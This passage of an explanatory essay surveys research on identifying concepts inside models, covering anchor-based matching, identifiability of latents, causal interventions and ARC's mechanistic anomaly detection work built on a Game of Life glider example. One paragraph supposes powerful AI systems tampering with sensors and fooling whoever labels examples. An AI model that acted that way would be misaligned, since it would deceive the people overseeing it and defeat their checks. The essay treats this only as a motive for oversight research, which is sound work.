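Other methods combine a few known pairs with information about the whole collection. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that knowing one pair in 100 was enough to match individual items about as well as knowing every pair. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a way to find more anchors from a few initial ones.

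However, pairs from ordinary data can't distinguish between concepts that agree on those data. Suppose the anchors are 500 photographs of the vault, each paired with a correct report of whether the diamond is there. If the diamond is there whenever it appears to be, every anchor fits both "a diamond" and "something that looks like a diamond". If the two concepts disagree in one case in a thousand, 500 random pairs have about a 61 per cent chance of including no such case, and a 99.95 per cent chance if they disagree in one case in a million. Kordes and Dorent drew their anchors at random, but suggest choosing them deliberately in fields like medical imaging, where an expert has to label each pair.

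### Latents that observations can't identify

Researchers can also try to work out which latent variables produced the data without starting from known matches. A latent is *identifiable* if it is the same in every model that fits the evidence, apart from harmless differences such as units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes identifiability as a claim about what researchers can recover from the evidence, not about what exists.

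Observations alone don't usually make latents identifiable. In the 2010s, researchers tried to train networks without labels to find *disentangled* representations, in which each variable tracks one factor, such as an object's colour or size. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proved that this is impossible in general without further assumptions about the method and the data.

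For example, suppose the temperature $t$ and brightness $l$ of rooms vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Define two other variables:

$$a=\frac{t+l}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{t-l}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance. Since $a$ and $b$ determine $t$ and $l$, we can rewrite a model that generates pictures of rooms from $t$ and $l$ to use $a$ and $b$ instead. Both versions give every picture the same probability, so no number of pictures can show which is right, even though warming a room changes only one variable in the first version and both in the second.

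The same construction works for other distributions. We can make each variable normally distributed by matching percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert the results back to the original distributions. The result resembles the weather station example, in which Bob replaced wind with a combination of wind and rain.

The proof assumes independent latents, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says a similar result should hold for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that leads training to the right solution anyway. Training might therefore find the right latents in practice, but the observations can't guarantee it.

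### Interventions

Suppose someone installs thermostats that keep every room at nearly the same temperature without affecting its brightness. The variance of $t$ falls from 1 to 0.01, and $l$ stays the same. In the other version, the variances of $a$ and $b$ both fall to 0.505, and their correlation becomes −0.98. If we know that the thermostats changed only one latent, we can reject $a$ and $b$ as the latents.

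If humidity were a third independent latent, the thermostats would still let us mix it with brightness. Theorems in *causal representation learning*, the study of how to recover latents and the causal relations between them, therefore often require interventions on every latent. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main result, which is that only one set of latents and causal relations fits the data, given interventions on each latent and fairly weak assumptions about the latents or how they generate the data.

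That solution is unique only up to order and scale. We could renumber the latents, or double every recorded temperature, and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. So the theorems can recover a variable that behaves like temperature, but someone still has to recognise it as temperature.

The assumptions are often hard to meet. Many of the theorems require *perfect* interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. An ideal thermostat does this by making a room's temperature independent of the weather. Photographs or text may have too many latents behind them to intervene on each one, and nobody can directly set some latents, such as psychological traits. Even a complete list of the true latents might not include the concepts people use.

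Rajendran and colleagues therefore propose a more modest goal, which is to identify only the concepts of interest rather than every latent. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of latents, and they replace interventions with filtering. To study "dark red", a researcher would collect pictures of all kinds of objects and keep the ones that look dark red. They prove that filtering can identify *n* concepts from *n* + 2 such sets of pictures, provided the sets are varied enough. With a thousand latents and two concepts of interest, that means four sets of pictures instead of a thousand interventions.

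The filter is limited by what the person collecting the pictures can perceive. The theorem allows for random mistakes, but not for a fake that fools the collector every time. If the collector keeps every picture that seems to show a diamond, the method will identify the concept of seeming to show a diamond.

### Interventions on language models

Similar guarantees exist for language models, but they vary in strength. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) notes that earlier results identify only linear subspaces. Those results can determine latents as a group, like the one that contained both rain and wind, without separating its members. The paper proves a stronger result that identifies each latent separately, for a class of models in which concepts form a hierarchy.

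*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) provides a guarantee for concepts that affect each other both at the same point in a text and later on. Its method recovered the right causal structure from artificial data, including data on the scale of a real language model. It also found interpretable patterns in a real model's activations, but this is weaker evidence because the model's true latents are unknown, so the patterns can't be checked against them.

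*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns against relying on interpretability to narrow the choice. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds may make sense to people even if another set would fit the network's activity equally well. Intervening on the network helps, but researchers have to change its activity many times and get people to label the results.

Changing a network's activity shows how the network uses a variable, but not whether that variable tracks the room's temperature or the thermometer's reading. To find that out, someone has to warm the thermometer's bulb without warming the room, or give the network a description of a room where someone has done so.

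Researchers can compare two versions of a text that differ in only one respect. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does this with the language the text is written in. If the model represents the difference between English and French linearly, switching from one to the other should move its internal state in about the same direction whatever the text is about. It is difficult to change nothing else, and Al Zami and colleagues couldn't fully manage it when they matched questions for their lie detector.

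### The reason for a correlation

Two concepts may agree on all the available data for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use those reasons to tell the concepts apart, even in cases that nobody can label. It explains the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change at every step according to simple rules. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square right and one square down every four steps.

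In the example, some scientists don't know the rules and can observe only two cells, through sensors A and B. The cells are 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to travel between them. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps. It does so on 0.01 per cent, 100 times as often. The scientists suspect that some object travels from A to B. They call it a glider, though they don't know what it consists of.

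They train a model to predict the sensors. Suppose it works by filling a grid at random, with 10 per cent of the cells alive, and then running the rules. To find gliders in this model, they look for an argument that explains why the pattern is so common:

- If they treat all the cells as independent, the sensors should be unrelated, so the extra cases remain unexplained.
- At any given position, the starting grid has about a 0.004 per cent chance of containing a glider. If nothing is in its way, a glider on the right diagonal sets off A and then B 100 steps later. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004 per cent of steps, which is much closer to the true figure.

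The argument also provides a test for new cases. When the sensors fire 100 steps apart, the scientists can check whether the model's grid contained a glider with a clear path. In this simple model, they could see what is happening by looking at the five cells. The hope is that a program could run the same kind of check on a network too complicated for anyone to understand.

### How a different reason reveals a different concept

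The sensors could also fire 100 steps apart because a pattern called an acorn appears between them and expands until it sets off both. Suppose gliders explain 99.99 per cent of the correlation in the training data and acorns explain the rest. The scientists search for an argument that explains at least 99.9 per cent of the correlation but doesn't apply to the new case. If an acorn caused the new case, an argument that leaves out acorns meets both conditions, so they flag the case as a possible anomaly. If acorns had caused nearly all of the correlation in training, the same procedure would have identified acorns instead.

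This procedure can reject genuine gliders too. A *glider gun* is a machine that produces one glider after another. The original argument covers only gliders that were present at the start, so the scientists would flag a glider from a gun as an anomaly. Examples of gliders from guns would fix this, but the scientists might not be able to get any. For example, if only powerful AI systems build glider guns, those systems could also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the examples.

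One possible solution is to find the *latest common cause* of the two sensors firing. A glider sets off both sensors however it formed, so the gun that made it is an earlier cause. To test a new case, the scientists would look for an argument that explains both the usual correlation and why each sensor fired this time. They would flag the case only if at least one such argument failed to explain why the sensors fired together. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure this will work, partly because it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case.

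The procedure could also flag every new case. Each one has some feature that was rare in training, such as an unusual combination of live cells far from the sensors. The scientists could limit the original argument to cases without that feature. The restricted argument would still explain nearly all the training data but wouldn't apply to the new case. The Alignment Research Center hopes to exclude such artificial restrictions, but hasn't shown how to do so in general.

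In the strawberry example, the method starts from the fact that a certain shape, colour, flavour and seed pattern usually occur together. The usual reason is that strawberry plants produce fruit with all these properties. A laboratory imitation has them for a different reason, so it doesn't count as a strawberry. Neither does an exact atom-by-atom copy, whose properties occur together only because a machine reproduced them. The post that introduces the example eventually concludes that this is right, but someone who only wants to eat the strawberry might disagree.

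The result also depends on how strict the tests were in training. The proposal requires an argument to explain 99.9999 per cent of the cases in which the strawberry properties occur together. If one in a thousand of those cases were a fake that had passed every test, an argument that left out fakes would not meet this requirement, so fakes would count as strawberries.

### The state of the explanation programme

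The glider method needs a precise account of when an argument explains a network's behaviour. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more specific goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). ARC wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, and to do so more accurately than the usual method of random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs.

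ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a network as a way to estimate the network's average error without measuring that error on examples. *Competing with sampling* allows such an explanation to be as large and as hard for people to understand as the network itself, because a program would use it.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of simple, untrained networks with random weights. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, without running the network. ARC considers this part of the "base case" and hopes to extend it to trained networks.

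The part of the programme closest to the glider example, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, has advanced less. It is the attempt to recognise when a network's output looks good for an unusual reason. In the 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside for now, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible.

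Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original report on the diamond in the vault, returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help people train models on the causes of what they observe, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main difficulty.

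### Concepts that survive learning

A concept such as "strawberry" should also still apply as the model improves, even after it learns quantum field theory. Designers could therefore test a candidate on several versions of a model, or on many of the hypotheses in a universal predictor such as AIXI. This test is similar to the redundancy condition for natural latents, with hypotheses in place of parts of the data.

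A rule that counts "type-6 objects" would fail such a test because it stops working if the next hypothesis has no object types. But "looks like a strawberry" would still pass, perhaps more easily than "strawberry", since some hypotheses may predict the pictures without representing the fruit separately.

Designers also can't easily know which hypotheses to include. Suppose they ignore one because its probability is 0.1 per cent. After 17 observations that are each twice as likely under this hypothesis as under the alternatives, its probability rises to about 99 per cent. If it has no counterpart of the strawberry concept, the concept will fail after passing every earlier test. The designers also can't test hypotheses that the machine hasn't reached yet.

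When the model changes, the designers have to solve the original matching problem again to find the new version of the concept. Checking after every small update makes this easier, but errors can build up. If a variable changes its answer in 1 per cent of cases at each update, it could disagree with the original in as many as half of cases after 50 updates.

Some changes are corrections, though. People once classed whales as fish, and the concept of fish would still include them if its classifications could never change. A stability test therefore requires someone to decide which changes are corrections and which are errors.

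### Choosing the cases that matter

A little well-chosen evidence can do more to distinguish two concepts than a huge amount of ordinary data. If labels are right 99 per cent of the time, one labelled case on which the concepts disagree changes the odds between them by a factor of 99. Cases on which they agree don't change the odds, however many there are.

Someone must already know what separates the intended concept from its rivals to find the informative cases. For example, they have to think of warming the thermometer's bulb or including a fake diamond among the anchors. If they rely on explanations, they must make the original tests strict enough to exclude most fakes, and if they rely on stability, they must recognise which revisions still mean the same thing.

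A program could search for cases in which two known candidates disagree, but it couldn't determine which answer people intended. The search also wouldn't help rule out a candidate that nobody had thought to include. In the example of the diamond in the vault, nobody can label the cases that would best distinguish the candidates.
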